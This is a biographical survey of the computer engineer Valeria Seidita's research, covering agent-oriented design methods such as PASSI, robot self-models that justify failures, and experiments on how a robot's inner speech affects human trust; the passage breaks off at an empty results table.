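# Valeria Seidita: software agents, robot self-models and human–robot trust

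## Education, career and early work on designing software agents

Valeria Seidita is an Italian computer engineer at the University of Palermo. She works on software agents, which are programs that pursue goals by choosing their own actions, and on robots that cooperate with people. Early in her career she studied how engineers should design agents, mostly with Massimo Cossentino of ICAR, the institute for high-performance computing and networking of Italy's National Research Council. Her work on robots that explain themselves to a human partner came later, although she began her research in the Robotics Laboratory of Palermo's computer engineering department, according to her ICAR staff profile, *Valeria Seidita*.

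Seidita graduated from the University of Palermo in electronic engineering, specialising in computers, in 2004, completed a doctorate in computer engineering in 2008 and joined the university's staff as a researcher in December 2011. The dates of the degree and the research post come from her curriculum vitae for the University of Palermo's *Elezioni rappresentanti nel Senato Accademico*, an election to the academic senate. In it she gave her field as software engineering, specifically models and techniques for building complex systems out of agents. In January 2024 the University of Palermo (2024) approved a committee's positive evaluation of her for an associate professorship, and she took up the post on 1 March. She was coordinating the degree course in robotics engineering by May 2025 and still held that role according to the University of Palermo's *Verbale della riunione del 30 aprile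 2026*, the minutes of a departmental teaching committee.

### Agents, beliefs and intentions

A BDI agent is a program organised around beliefs, desires and intentions. In a robot vacuum cleaner, the beliefs are what the robot takes to be true, for example that the battery is at 40 per cent, the kitchen floor is dirty and the bedroom door is shut. Its desires are its goals, such as clean floors in every room and a battery that never runs flat. It cannot pursue all of these at once, so it commits to a plan, such as cleaning the kitchen now and the bedroom after a recharge. That commitment is its intention. If somebody closes the kitchen door, one belief changes and the program has to choose another plan. Seidita's later robots run an extended version of this cycle.

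If a second robot does the mopping, it should not start on the kitchen until the first has finished there. The two therefore have to exchange messages, and "kitchen" and "finished" have to mean the same thing to both. Several agents that communicate and divide work among themselves form a multi-agent system.

Researchers disagree about how much a program must do to count as a software agent. In summer-school lectures titled *Documentation and Fragmentation of Agent Oriented Methodologies and Processes*, Molesini and Cossentino (2010) described a strict view from artificial intelligence, under which an agent must be intelligent, act on its own initiative and converse with other agents. They contrasted it with a looser view from software engineering, which includes any software component that runs its own thread of control and can take part in complicated exchanges. They adopted the looser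 view, partly because it includes plenty of existing software whose makers never thought of agents.

That choice explains why they wanted special design methods. Software engineers already had methods for object-oriented programs, in which an object typically sits idle until another part of the program calls it. An agent with its own thread of control may be busy when it receives a request, or may have a goal that conflicts with it (the vacuum cleaner needs to recharge). Molesini and Cossentino argued that object-oriented methods therefore fit agents badly, and that the Unified Modeling Language (UML), the standard set of diagrams for software design, does not suit agents in its existing form. Before anyone writes code, the team that builds the two cleaning robots has to write down which robot is responsible for each job, what each one needs to know and which messages pass between them, in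 a form that a different team could follow on the next project.

### PASSI, from requirements to code

PASSI (Process for Agent Societies Specification and Implementation) is Cossentino's method for designing software agents. It grew out of long work on robot software and covers development from the first statement of a problem to running code. Cossentino and Seidita (2014) explain in *PASSI*, a handbook chapter on the method, that it keeps UML, whatever its faults, because universities and industry both widely accept it. PASSI adapts the UML diagrams where agents need something different.

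*SPEM description of the PASSI process* (Cossentino, Sabatucci and Seidita, 2003) is the fullest early account of PASSI. It describes the process in SPEM, a notation for recording who does what in a software project and which documents the project produces. PASSI consists of five models, and a development team builds each in its own phase.

| Model | Steps in the 2003 description | What the team settles |
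|---|---|---|
| System requirements | Domain description, agent identification, role identification, task specification | What the system must do, and which agent is responsible for what |
| Agent society | Domain ontology, communication ontology, role description, protocol description | What the agents know and how they communicate |
| Agent implementation | Structure and behaviour, for the whole system and for each single agent | Classes and methods |
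| Code | Code reuse, code completion | The source code |
| Deployment | Deployment configuration | Which machine runs which agent, and how agents move between machines |

Much of what distinguishes PASSI is in its first phase. A system analyst draws the system's functions as use cases, which in UML show what a system does for its surroundings, and an expert in the application area helps refine them. A companion report from the same month, *Method Fragments from the PASSI process*, by Cossentino, Sabatucci and Seidita (2003), uses a small robot as its example, with use cases that include reading the sonar, reading the laser, fusing the sensor data, planning a path and controlling the engine.

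The analyst then groups the use cases into packages, and each package becomes an agent. For the small robot, one agent could handle perception, with both sensors and the fusion step, while a second plans paths and a third controls the engines. If a line between two use cases now crosses from one package to another, the analyst relabels it "communicate", because agents can interact only in this way, and points it from the agent that starts the exchange to the one that responds. The diagram becomes a first map of the agents and lets the team see early how much message traffic a given division of labour will cause. If the laser and the sonar were in separate agents, for example, every fused reading would need messages between them.

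In the rest of the phase, the analyst draws scenarios as sequence diagrams to find the roles each agent plays. A role is a collection of tasks that serve a sub-goal. An activity diagram for each agent then serves as a plan of its behaviour, showing which outside events trigger which tasks.

In the agent society phase, an ontology expert joins the team. An ontology is a structured description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate, and here it sets the vocabulary for messages. For the cleaning robots, this phase includes deciding what "finished" means. The designers specify each communication by the knowledge it carries, the language of its content and the protocol it follows.

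The agents become classes and methods only in the third phase. Programmers then reuse what they can from a library of diagrams with attached code and write the rest. The 2003 description also includes testing, first of individual agents against the original requirements and then of how the agents cooperate, but not as a separate phase.

Cossentino and Seidita counted twelve activities in 2014, while the 2003 description has fifteen steps. The difference is probably in how the steps are grouped, since counting the two ontology steps as one and the four implementation steps as two (structure and behaviour) gives twelve.

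Credit for PASSI itself belongs to Cossentino, who alone wrote the 2005 account that other researchers cite, for example in *Formal Development of Multi-Agent Systems with FPASSI*. Seidita co-wrote both reports of December 2003, the year before she graduated, and the 2014 chapter. Her contribution in these works was to help describe PASSI precisely enough that other people could follow it, compare it with rival methods and divide it into parts.

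PASSI designs are written in UML, which is only semi-formal, so checking them for errors is inefficient. FPASSI translates the designs into a formal language. A tool can then validate some of the behaviour diagrams and check properties of single agents and of groups before coding starts. The paper illustrates this with an ATM.

### Assembling a method from fragments

Cossentino and Seidita needed to prototype some robot applications quickly, and several companies wanted a process shorter than PASSI. The two researchers built a new process, Agile PASSI, by reusing parts of other processes rather than trimming PASSI. They described this work in *Composition of a New Process to Meet Agile Needs Using Method Engineering* (2005).

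Seidita's doctoral thesis takes up the idea behind that exercise, known as situational method engineering. Because no single design method suits every project, engineers store reusable pieces of existing methods, called method fragments, and assemble them into a new method for each situation. The alternative, as Molesini and Cossentino note, is tailoring, where a team customises one existing process. Assembly gives more freedom but needs far more preparation, because someone must first divide existing methods into fragments and describe them well enough for others to find and combine.

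In the 2003 report on fragments, Cossentino and colleagues divided PASSI into fifteen fragments, one for each step in the table above. The first, Domain Description, starts from a problem statement and a set of scenarios. The system analyst identifies use cases, then refines them with the domain expert's help, producing a use-case diagram, a requirements document and a glossary. According to its entry, the fragment usually comes at the very beginning of a process, though a fragment for eliciting requirements may precede it. The report was still at version 0.1, and the entry had only "None" under the heading for advice on combining the fragment with others.

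A method designer with many fragments to choose from needs a way to search them. In *A repository of fragments for agent systems design*, Seidita, Cossentino and Gaglio (2006) classified each fragment by the part of a process it supports (an activity, a role or a work product) and by the concepts it works on. Classifying fragments by concept required a metamodel, a model of the concepts a design may use and how they relate. In object-oriented design, these concepts include class, attribute and operation. Metamodels for agents usually include role, goal, task, plan and communication. Someone designing a particular system creates instances of these concepts. For example, "mops the kitchen" is an instance of a task.

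Each agent method had its own metamodel. In a 2005 paper comparing PASSI with Agile PASSI, Cossentino, Gaglio and colleagues, including Seidita, wrote that one metamodel might define a term that another lacked, or use the same word in a different sense. They thought the confusion could delay the spread of agents beyond research. It also makes it harder to assemble a method from fragments, because a fragment that produces "tasks" in one sense is no use to a following fragment that needs them in another. Seidita later took part in an attempt to merge the best of four methods (Gaia, Tropos, SODA and PASSI) into one metamodel, described in *Towards Filling the Gap Between AOSE Methodologies and Infrastructure* (2008).

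Once the concepts are settled, the metamodel can also guide the assembly. Seidita, Cossentino and colleagues (2010), in *The Metamodel*, proposed an algorithm that determines the order in which designers should define the concepts. In PASSI, for example, an agent is a package of use cases, so designers must define the requirements before the agents. A method designer can follow this order, searching the repository for a fragment that defines the first concept, then for one that takes that concept as input and defines the next. Earlier practice had phases for this work but no well-defined techniques, so organisations depended on the skill of individual method designers.

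Seidita and colleagues wrote that their algorithm makes the approach repeatable and usable "even by not very skilled personnel". They demonstrated it by constructing ASPECS, a process for developing societies of agents with a changing hierarchy. This is decent evidence that the approach can produce a complete process, and later work extended ASPECS, so its use went beyond the demonstration. But the demonstration did not test the claim about unskilled users, which would require comparing processes produced by novices with and without the algorithm.

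The evidence for Agile PASSI is of the same kind. Cossentino and Seidita called the work an experiment and presented the new process, with the requirements that had shaped it, as the outcome. It is now clear enough that a team can assemble a shorter process from fragments, but this does not establish whether the companies then built better software or built it sooner. Seidita, Cossentino and Gaglio (2007) also used the word "experiment" in the subtitle of *Adapting PASSI to Support a Goal Oriented Approach: a Situational Method Engineering Experiment*.

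A repository is most useful when many groups contribute to it, which requires them to agree on what a fragment is. FIPA, a standards body for agent technology, had made a first attempt at a definition. In *Method fragments for agent design methodologies*, Cossentino, Gaglio and colleagues (2007), again including Seidita, modified it slightly to describe each fragment from the points of view of process, reuse, storage and implementation. Two years later, in the call for FIPA's *Design Process Documentation and Fragmentation Working Group* (2009), the organisers acknowledged that there was still no single standard definition. They added that fragments were hard to extract because designers documented their methods in such different ways.

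So the group began with a documentation template, which became an IEEE-FIPA standard in 2012 and assumes no particular method, metamodel or notation. An author first describes the process in general and its metamodel, then goes into detail. *How to extract fragments from agent oriented design processes* (Seidita, Cossentino and Chella, 2013) followed with guidelines for dividing a process into fragments, meant to keep the fragments uniform however the method was originally documented. The 2014 handbook that contains the PASSI chapter came out of this effort, and Seidita edited it with Cossentino, Vincent Hilaire and Ambra Molesini. The template may well be the most lastingly useful part of her work on methods, since it lets a reader compare two methods side by side even if nobody ever combines their fragments into a new one.

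Assembling a design process by hand is tedious, so the group wrote software for it. Caico, Cossentino, Seidita and colleagues presented the tool in *MetaMeth*. Engineers can use it to define a new design process and to carry it out. Cossentino, Sabatucci, Seidita and Gaglio explained in *An Expert System for the Design of Agents* (2007) that the tool is itself a multi-agent system. Its agents reason about the designer's work and adapt to support different notations and kinds of process.

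Seidita then worked with Cossentino, Antonio Chella and others to devise a graphical notation for BDI agents written for Jason, a platform for programming such agents. *A Notation for Modeling Jason-Like BDI Agents* (2012) describes the notation and a tool that generates part of an agent's code from the diagrams. She also worked on PASSIC, a process for designing what its developers called self-conscious robots, from analysis to implementation.

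All these methods assume that the designers know the requirements before the system runs. *Engineering Self-adaptive Systems* (2019), a retrospective chapter on three projects, challenges this assumption. When requirements and surroundings keep changing, the solution emerges while the system is running, so a process that fixes it at design time is no longer suitable. A robot that shares a task with a person presents much the same problem, because nobody can specify in advance everything the person will do.

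### Other research

Since 2022 Seidita has also worked with Maria Mannone and Chella on quantum computing for swarms of simple robots. In *Modeling and designing a robotic swarm* (2023) they represented the interactions between neighbouring robots as a quantum circuit and tested it on simulators and quantum computers. Another 2023 paper applied quantum path planning to a search-and-rescue mission. She is also one of thirteen authors, led by Yasamin Moghbelan, of *A Smart Motor Rehabilitation System* (2024), which combines networked devices with humanoid robotics.

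## Robots that model themselves and justify their actions

A person and a robot carrying boxes across a room together have to keep deciding who does what, because the robot's battery may run low or someone may leave a chair in the way. Researchers call this kind of work human–robot teaming. Seidita began studying it in 2018 with Antonio Chella, Arianna Pipitone and Francesco Lanza, whose doctorate she co-supervised.

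In *Human-Robot Teaming*, Chella, Lanza and colleagues (2018) argued that a team depends on some factors that nobody can know before the task begins. They proposed studying how people work in teams and reproducing this in a robot. The robot would need a model of itself and a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others. In *Inside the Robot's Mind During Human-Robot Interaction*, Lanza, Seidita and colleagues (2019) listed what designers would have to know to plan a whole mission in advance: every object in the room, every action the robot can perform, who will perform each action, and every change that the robot or the person might cause.

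*Self-Consciousness and Theory of Mind for a Robot Developing Trust Relationships* (Chella, 2019), the final report of a project funded by the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research until that year, describes a good human teammate. She knows the team's goal and decides which part of it to take on. She knows what she can do, asks how to do what she cannot, and hands some actions to others. She also explains what she is doing and, if she cannot do something, why not. This ability to explain became the centre of Seidita's work with robots.

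The group's first step was a cognitive architecture, a plan of the parts a robot's control program needs and how information passes between them. *A cognitive architecture for human-robot teaming interaction* (Chella, Lanza and Seidita, 2019) starts from the usual loop, in which a robot observes its surroundings, chooses an action, carries it out and observes again. It then adds the robot's own state to what the robot observes, so the program can reason about a low battery in the same way as it reasons about a box by the door. The architecture also has components for trust and emotions, although later robots mostly used knowledge of objects and of their own abilities.

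### The trust relation

A person who considers handing a job to the robot needs some idea of how far to trust it. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, of the Italian National Research Council's institute for cognitive sciences and technologies, had worked on trust and delegation since the 1990s. In 2019 they joined Chella, Lanza and Seidita to apply their theory to a robot. Castelfranchi, Chella and colleagues, in *Endowing Robots with Self-Modeling Abilities for Trustful Human-Robot Interactions*, began from a relation with five parts:

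TRUST(X, Y, C, τ, gX)

| Part | Definition | In a box-carrying task |
|---|---|---|
| X, the trustor | An agent with a goal of its own | The person |
| Y, the trustee | The agent that X may rely on | The robot |
| C, the context | The circumstances in which Y acts | The room and what is in it |
| τ, the causal process | An act α by Y and its result p, written τ = (α, p) | Carrying the box, after which the box is in its new place |
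| gX, the goal | What X wants to achieve | The box in the right position |

In the original theory, the goal is part of the result and sometimes coincides with it. Castelfranchi and colleagues simplified this by treating the two as the same.

The relation lists what somebody has to specify before a claim about trust means much, but it does not produce a number. A person may trust a robot to carry a cardboard box but not a tray of glasses (a different τ), or to carry the box across an empty room but not a crowded one (a different C). In this theory, trust is a state of mind made up of beliefs and goals, and delegation is the decision to act on it.

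Delegation ranges from the trustor giving a direct order to the trustee acting on the trustor's behalf without one. The 2019 paper deals only with what the theory calls literal help, where the trustor hands over a sub-goal, the plan for reaching it and the expected result, and the trustee does exactly what was delegated.

Seidita and her co-authors treated the person as the trustor and the robot as the trustee. Their central assumption was that a person's trust in the robot may follow from the robot's ability to justify the outcome of its actions, especially when it fails. In research on trust between agents, the trustor usually judges the trustee's reliability from past encounters or third-party reports, whereas here the trustee provides the information for that judgement.

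### Tying each action to its beliefs

A robot can justify a failure only if it has a model of what the failed action required. The authors illustrated this with a person at a desk who wants to leave the room. She has to stand up, walk to the door, unlock it and go out. To unlock the door, she has to know that it takes a key and have the key with her. If she finds that she doesn't have it, she knows which step failed and why. A program that represented the whole task as a single action could detect only that it had not left the room.

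Castelfranchi and colleagues therefore split τ. The act α becomes a set of small plans, α = π₁ ∪ π₂ ∪ … ∪ πₙ, with a partial result for each. Every small plan then has two components:

πᵢ = γᵢ ∘ Bᵢ

Here γᵢ is a single action, Bᵢ is the part of the robot's beliefs that the action depends on, and ∘ joins the two. The set of all these pairs is the robot's self-model, its record of what it can do and what each action requires.

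The self-model enters the reasoning cycle of a BDI agent at two points. In the ordinary cycle, an agent that has committed to a plan works through its actions while checking whether the intention has succeeded or become impossible. Just before this stage, an added function called *action* collects the beliefs and capabilities relevant to each step. During execution, the agent evaluates each action and then calls *justify*, which takes the action and its beliefs and returns a justification. The paper places re-planning and asking the person for information at the same point in the cycle, but leaves building them for later.

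In a report for the Air Force, Chella describes the same model, calling the ability "self-consciousness" and the function *explain*. "Self-model" is the better term, since the program relies on a table of actions and their requirements.

### The NAO and the box

The model was tried on a NAO, a small humanoid robot made by SoftBank Robotics. The implementation used Jason and CArtAgO, a companion tool that represents the environment and carries out the agent's actions in it. The robot's main goal was to put a box in the right position, and it had three sub-goals: find the box, grasp it and reach the destination. To reach the destination, the robot had to walk ahead while holding the box, and each of these actions had its own beliefs.

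| Action | Beliefs it depends on | If the condition holds | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | Battery level and battery limit | The level is at or above the limit, and the robot walks | The robot says "My battery is exhaust. Please let me charge." |
| Hold the box | Whether the box has dropped, and the settings for vision | The box has not dropped, and the robot carries on | The robot says "The box is dropped." |

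The published code has two versions of each action, with opposite conditions. If the battery level is below the limit, the program selects the version that makes the robot speak instead of the one that makes it walk. The same belief therefore stops the robot and triggers its explanation, so the robot cannot give a reason other than the one that stopped it. The approach also adds little work for the programmer, who still works in Jason and only has to match knowledge to actions.

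But a programmer wrote both sentences in advance, along with the conditions that trigger them. Nothing in the published excerpt composes a reason from the robot's beliefs. If the robot's hand jammed and no condition mentioned the hand, the robot would say nothing about it. This seriously limits a model meant to help in surroundings that its designers do not fully know. The assignment tree (the diagram that links goals to actions and actions to beliefs) may help designers anticipate failures, but they still have to think of each condition themselves.

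The trial was also simple in that no person gave the robot its job. The researchers set the goal in the code to simulate a command, so the robot was the only real participant in the exchange between trustor and trustee. Castelfranchi and colleagues called this part of the paper a validation, and it shows that the software runs on a real robot and that the robot speaks at the right moment. But they did not measure whether hearing about the battery changed anyone's trust, so they left their central assumption untested.

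### Simulating an action before taking it

The NAO with the box detects a problem only after it occurs. Anticipation, an addition to the architecture, lets a robot try out an action in simulation first. The robot selects an action, generates the state of the world that should result, and compares it with the state its goal requires. If the two match, it acts; otherwise, it looks for another action. The design also includes a queue of alternative situations for the robot to fall back on when circumstances change.

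Lanza and colleagues built a first prototype with Unreal Engine, software normally used for video games. An on-screen avatar walked the robot's planned route before the robot did. The screen also showed the robot's knowledge as corridors that a person could walk through, one for each concept in the robot's ontology. At that stage, information passed only from the robot to the simulator, so a person could watch the robot's reasoning but not correct it there.

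In the first trial, a NAO robot had to get around an obstacle to reach a position. The researchers then added a second obstacle that was not in the robot's ontology. When the robot perceived the new object, it stopped, added the object to the simulation, calculated another route, had the avatar walk that route, and set off again.

Sometimes the robot gave up even though a route was open. The researchers had placed the obstacles themselves, but they couldn't see why it gave up by looking at it. The simulator displayed an extra obstacle directly in front of the robot. The robot had turned slightly inaccurately while avoiding the first obstacle, so its sensors had picked up the same object again and the program had recorded it as a new one.

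The second trial produced a similar mistake. The robot's ontology divided objects into furniture, which was heavy and which the robot could not carry, and cutlery, which it could. When the robot first encountered a fork, it asked the person about it and added it to its knowledge, but then refused to carry it. The researchers found in the simulator that the robot had classified the fork as furniture.

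These two failures are more informative than the successes, and they expose a weakness in the NAO's justifications. A robot with only the *justify* step would have said that no path was available, or that the fork was too heavy. Either statement would have accurately reported a false belief, and a person who heard it might well have gone to move an obstacle that did not exist. The simulator did better because it let people inspect the knowledge that produced the stated reason, though they had to know where to look.

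Lanza and colleagues concluded from their own first tests that the simulator improved the quality of the interaction. They left measuring people's confidence and trust to later experiments.

### An agent that sends messages to itself

The NAO gave its justification at the end, once an action had failed or proved impossible. In a 2022 workshop paper, *Can agents talk about what they are doing?*, Seidita, Lanza and colleagues next used speech acts to have an agent comment on an action from selection to completion. Speech acts come from the theory of J. L. Austin and John Searle that saying something is a way of doing something. Agent programmers had already adopted the idea. For example, when one Jason agent tells another that a door is open, the message changes what the second agent believes.

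Seidita and colleagues had the agent address such a message to itself. It could have changed its beliefs without one, but a message is something an outsider can read. They linked this to inner speech, the silent self-talk by which people plan and regulate what they do, which the group had already made part of its research goal in *The Inner Life of a Robot in Human-Robot Teaming*, by Chella, Lanza and colleagues (2020). The extended cycle has four steps for each action:

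1. The agent evaluates the conditions that must hold before and after the action.
2. A function called *rehearsal* reasons about the action, the beliefs tied to it and the agent's desires.
3. The agent updates its beliefs and desires with the result.
4. It calls *justify*, as before.

For a test, the researchers adapted an exercise from the Jason website in which four software agents work on a grid. A Builder needs three types of resource, and three Collectors search for them and bring them back. In the original, the Builder tracks what it still needs and the Collectors simply obey. The researchers moved that check to the Collectors to give them something to reason about. When a Collector finds a resource that the Builder still needs, it sends itself a message that the resource is needed. It then checks again, now holding that belief, and starts to mine. Once the Builder announces that it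 has enough, the Collector sends itself a message withdrawing the belief and moves on.

The messages appear on a programmer's console, in a form such as "resource_needed". The paper, which its authors described as a very early step, shows that a BDI agent can pass its own reasoning through a public channel without a new programming language. No human took part, so the paper does not show whether anyone other than a programmer would understand the output.

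A version with CArtAgO followed in 2023. Sabella, Seidita and Chella (2023), in *Un Agente in Grado di Giustificare le Proprie Azioni*, moved the approach to a scenario where a robot and a person set a table. The agent gives its justification before it acts, which would leave a person time to object. They chose this scenario because the group had already used it in experiments with people, which would let them eventually compare the two systems. A second Air Force grant, for the RESPECT project, partly supported this work.

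In the slides for their talk *Agents and Robots Justify Actions*, Sabella, Seidita and Chella (2023) acknowledged that the scenario was very simple, that the agent's knowledge had to be accurate, and that people without experience needed considerable effort to learn Jason.

### A design method for self-disclosing robots

That last difficulty led Seidita back to her earlier subject. *Agents Showing Self-Disclosure. A Preliminary Methodological Approach* (Seidita, Sabella and Chella, 2023) proposed a method for designing robots of this kind. The paper uses "self-disclosure" to mean that a robot volunteers relevant information about itself, including its abilities, intentions and limitations. Explanation is narrower and concerns why the robot did a particular thing.

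They reviewed established methods for BDI agents and found that the usual treatment of goals did not fit a team. Those methods generally break a goal into parts and assign the parts to different agents, often within a hierarchy. Members of a team are peers who share one goal, and they break it down only to find the actions for a plan. The new method therefore identifies a role first, gives the role a task, and only then decides which agent will perform it, whereas PASSI identifies agents before roles.

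The method has five phases: system requirements, team design, team implementation, system implementation and testing. Only the first two have detailed activities so far. Seidita's group derived the method from the table-setting scenario and planned to describe it with the IEEE-FIPA template that she had helped to produce. As with her earlier methods, the evidence that it works is that her group arrived at it by building a system. According to the paper, rehearsal in the current software changes the agent's beliefs, and through them its later choices, but does not yet affect its reasoning directly.

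### Lanza's thesis and the robot's trust in people

Lanza's doctoral thesis at Palermo, *Human-Robot Teaming Interaction* (2021), brought much of this work together. Salvatore Gaglio supervised it, with Chella and Seidita as co-supervisors, and Lanza called Seidita his mentor in the acknowledgements. The thesis combines the trust model and anticipation with methods for acquiring knowledge while the robot is running. It also addresses a limitation of the NAO model, which could report that an action was impossible but could not find an alternative. When a Jason agent has no plan for a goal, Lanza's system passes the problem to an external reasoning program that tries to compose one. Another chapter applies the architecture to healthcare, with agents that assist physicians.

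The thesis also covers a model that a robot uses to estimate whether its human partner deserves trust. Lanza, Vinanzi and colleagues, including Seidita, describe it in *A Global Workspace Theory Model for Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019). It borrows from global workspace theory, Bernard Baars's account of consciousness as a stage on which specialised processes compete for attention. Two processes compete in the model. One, which Samuele Vinanzi and others had already built, judges people by experience. The robot plays a game in which a person suggests where a sticker is hidden, and it learns from the outcome who helps and who tricks it. The other process would judge people by signs such as facial expression, tone of voice and direction of gaze, and by age and gender.

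The 2019 paper proposed a model but reported no experiment, and it did not explain how the model would choose between the two estimates. Lanza's thesis reports a software module for both processes. The 2019 paper also needed to justify its use of age and gender more fully. It argued that social signals differ between groups and the robot should interpret them accordingly, but a network trained on such data could also learn to distrust a group as such. *The ATTUNE model for Artificial Trust Towards Human Operators* (Petousakis, Cangelosi and colleagues, 2024), which has one author in common with the 2019 paper, relies on evidence closer to the task. It estimated a robot's trust in the person steering it from measures that include the operator's attention and where the operator intends to go.

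### Whether a justified failure earns trust

The five-part relation suggests that an explanation might protect trust by narrowing what a person loses trust in after a failure. Suppose the NAO stops halfway across the room and says nothing. The person knows little except that the robot failed, and may conclude that it is unreliable in general. If the robot says that its battery is low, the person can attribute the failure to a temporary problem, recharge the robot and delegate the same task again.

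The same reasoning implies that a good explanation should sometimes reduce trust. If a robot drops every second box and reports each drop, a person who relies on it more because of those reports is making a mistake. Calibrated trust, which matches what the machine can do, is a better aim than more trust. The 2019 paper does not distinguish between the two, and it does not cover a robot that confidently reports a false belief, as the robot with the fork would have done.

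Any test must also account for people's experience of how the robot performs. Alzahrani and Ahmad (2025) had people play a game with a robot over four sessions and found that trust developed progressively. They did not vary the robot's explanations, so their result neither supports nor refutes the assumption. But it does mean that a person's reaction to the first explained failure is a weak guide to their view after the tenth. A direct test would give two groups the same robot with the same failures over several sessions, let it justify itself to only one group, and record both when people chose to rely on it and how they rated it.

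Seidita and her colleagues later measured trust in a robot that talks while it works. According to Sabella and colleagues, those experiments used ACT-R, a different cognitive architecture, so they do not test the BDI agent's *justify* step.

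## Robot inner speech and human trust

Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot on wheels, helped people set a table in those trust experiments. With some of them, it talked to itself aloud while it worked. Seidita and her colleagues call this robot inner speech, after people's silent self-talk.

### Inner speech in people and in a robot

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that inner speech starts as conversation. A parent talks a small child through a puzzle, and the child later repeats the instructions aloud while working alone, a stage psychologists call private speech. Eventually the child uses the words silently. Private speech is most frequent at age three or four and has mostly gone silent by ten, according to *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech* (Chella, Pipitone and colleagues, 2020), though many adults still talk to themselves when searching for something.

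Jean Piaget, by contrast, thought that children's self-directed talk had no particular function and died out. Later experiments support Vygotsky, at least on self-control. *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust* (Geraci, D'Amico and colleagues, 2021) cites one in which people responded more impulsively when a task kept them from talking to themselves.

Antonio Chella and Arianna Pipitone designed the architecture that gives a robot inner speech and developed it in the 2020 paper with Alain Morin and Famira Racy, who study self-awareness in people. Seidita did not co-write that paper but joined the work when the group began studying trust. The design follows the Standard Model of the Mind, an outline that other researchers drew from existing cognitive architectures, including ACT-R.

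The robot relies mainly on working memory, which holds whatever it is dealing with at the moment, and declarative memory, which holds facts as a network of concepts. In this network, for example, an apple is a food and a red apple is a kind of apple.

Suppose Pepper's camera picks out an apple on a table. The perception software turns the image into the labels "apple", "round" and "green" and puts them in a queue. The word "apple" goes first into a small working-memory store that serves as an inner ear, in the same form as if somebody in the room had said it. The program looks the word up in declarative memory and produces the phrase "apple is a fruit", which it feeds back to the inner ear, either silently or by speaking it aloud and hearing it. The phrase brings up another fruit, the orange, so the robot looks for an orange, finds one, and then moves on to "knife".

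The step from apple to orange follows a rule that programmers wrote, but the step from fruit to knife comes from a small neural network trained on lists of objects that had appeared together. In both cases, the robot's words prompt it to look for something it had not yet noticed. The program uses this self-talk to work out what to do next, so a person who hears it is hearing some of the actual processing.

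### The case for thinking aloud

Chella and colleagues had suggested that hearing a robot talk to itself might help people decide how far to trust it. In 2021, two psychologists at Palermo, Alessandro Geraci and Antonella D'Amico, developed the idea with Pipitone, Seidita and Chella.

Part of Geraci and colleagues' argument is that thinking aloud would make a robot more transparent. If the robot could not reach an object, its partner would hear it go through the alternatives and be less surprised by its next move. The partner would also find it easier to understand and forgive a mistake. Geraci and colleagues cited a study by Kim and Hinds in which people blamed a robot less for unexpected behaviour when it explained itself. The reasoning behind Seidita's self-models is similar, although with self-models the robot explains a particular outcome rather than giving a running commentary.

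The rest of the argument is that talking to oneself is a very human habit, so people who overhear a robot doing it may credit the robot with something like a mind. Geraci and colleagues cited several studies in which people trusted machines more when the machines looked, sounded or behaved like people.

They also warned that trust has to be calibrated. Too much or too little can be fatal in an aircraft, because people misuse a machine they trust beyond its abilities and don't use one they trust too little, even when it would help.

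This warning is hard to reconcile with the appeal to human-likeness. In some of the studies that Geraci and colleagues relied on, people trusted a human-like interface more than a plain one that gave the same information and was equally reliable. The two levels of trust cannot both have been deserved, so a robot that gains trust in this way may make calibration worse. Transparency avoids this problem if the robot is transparent about things that matter. It can also make a robot seem less human. Geraci and colleagues cited another study in which children trusted a robot less, and thought it less human, once they learned that it lacked human psychological abilities.

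Geraci and colleagues also suggested that self-talk might increase trust by making the robot better at its job, in which case the trust would be earned. They called their discussion speculative because nobody had yet tested whether a robot's inner speech affects trust.

### Setting the table with Pepper

Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues, including Seidita, tested this in one experiment, which they reported in *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation* (2021) and *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism* (2023).

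Each participant had about 15 minutes to set a table with Pepper according to etiquette rules. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the table was a picture on a tablet. Participants could drag items such as a fork or a glass into place themselves, or tick a request on a list and have Pepper move the item on the screen. Black dots marked the correct places, but participants did not see which item belonged on which dot until the end. The researchers wanted participants to be able to doubt their own knowledge and perhaps be swayed by what the robot said.

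Everyone heard Pepper's outer speech, which was short, formal and factual. Only the experimental group also heard it talk to itself, in a chattier style. When it did, Pepper changed the pitch and volume of its voice and added a doubling effect, and the lights in its eyes and shoulders turned from white to rainbow colours. It also stopped gesturing and stood still.

The reports illustrate this with a participant called Bill, who asks Pepper to put the knife to the left of the plate, which breaks the rule that it belongs on the right. Pepper tells itself that Bill either does not know the rule or is testing it, and that the knife goes on the right. Then, in its ordinary voice, it asks him whether he really wants to break the rule. If he says yes, Pepper mutters "I don't want to disappoint him" and puts the knife on the left. If he says no, it announces that it will put the knife where it belongs,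 reminds itself that knives are dangerous, and adds that it is a robot and a knife can never hurt it.

The researchers had written all these sentences in advance. In the full architecture, Pepper would have assembled them from its network of concepts, but for the experiment the researchers replaced the network with a lookup table. Every touch of the screen and every request had a number that retrieved a sentence, and that sentence retrieved the next one, so everybody who did the same thing heard the same words. But Bill's answer determines where the knife goes, and the robot's self-talk doesn't affect it. The experiment could therefore show how people react to a robot that seems to think aloud, but not whether inner speech makes a robot better at its job.

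Bill's example also shows that the experimental condition combined several things. Only the remark about the knife's proper place gives a reason for what Pepper does, while the others give the robot a personality. The experimental group also heard more speech than the control group, along with jokes, rainbow lights and a strange second voice, and any of these could explain a difference between the groups. A control robot that made just as many friendly remarks, without giving reasons for its actions, would have separated the effect of transparency from that of companionship.

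### What happened to trust

Participants rated their trust in robots on a 15-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, and filled it in again 15 days later, after the session with Pepper. They also rated the robot from 1 to 5 on five other qualities.

In the 2021 report, Pipitone and colleagues gave results from 27 people, all of whom heard the robot's inner speech. Average trust rose from 65.70 to 68.91, a barely statistically significant increase (t = 2.06, with a threshold of about 2.06 for 26 degrees of freedom). The pandemic had kept the researchers from recruiting a control group, and they said they could not tell whether inner speech or simply meeting the robot had raised trust.

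The 2023 report added the missing comparison between 33 people who heard inner speech and 18 who did not. The last column of the table gives the p-value for the difference between the two groups' changes. A low value means a difference this large would be unusual if inner speech had no effect.

| Rating | With inner speech, before and after | Without inner speech, before and after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
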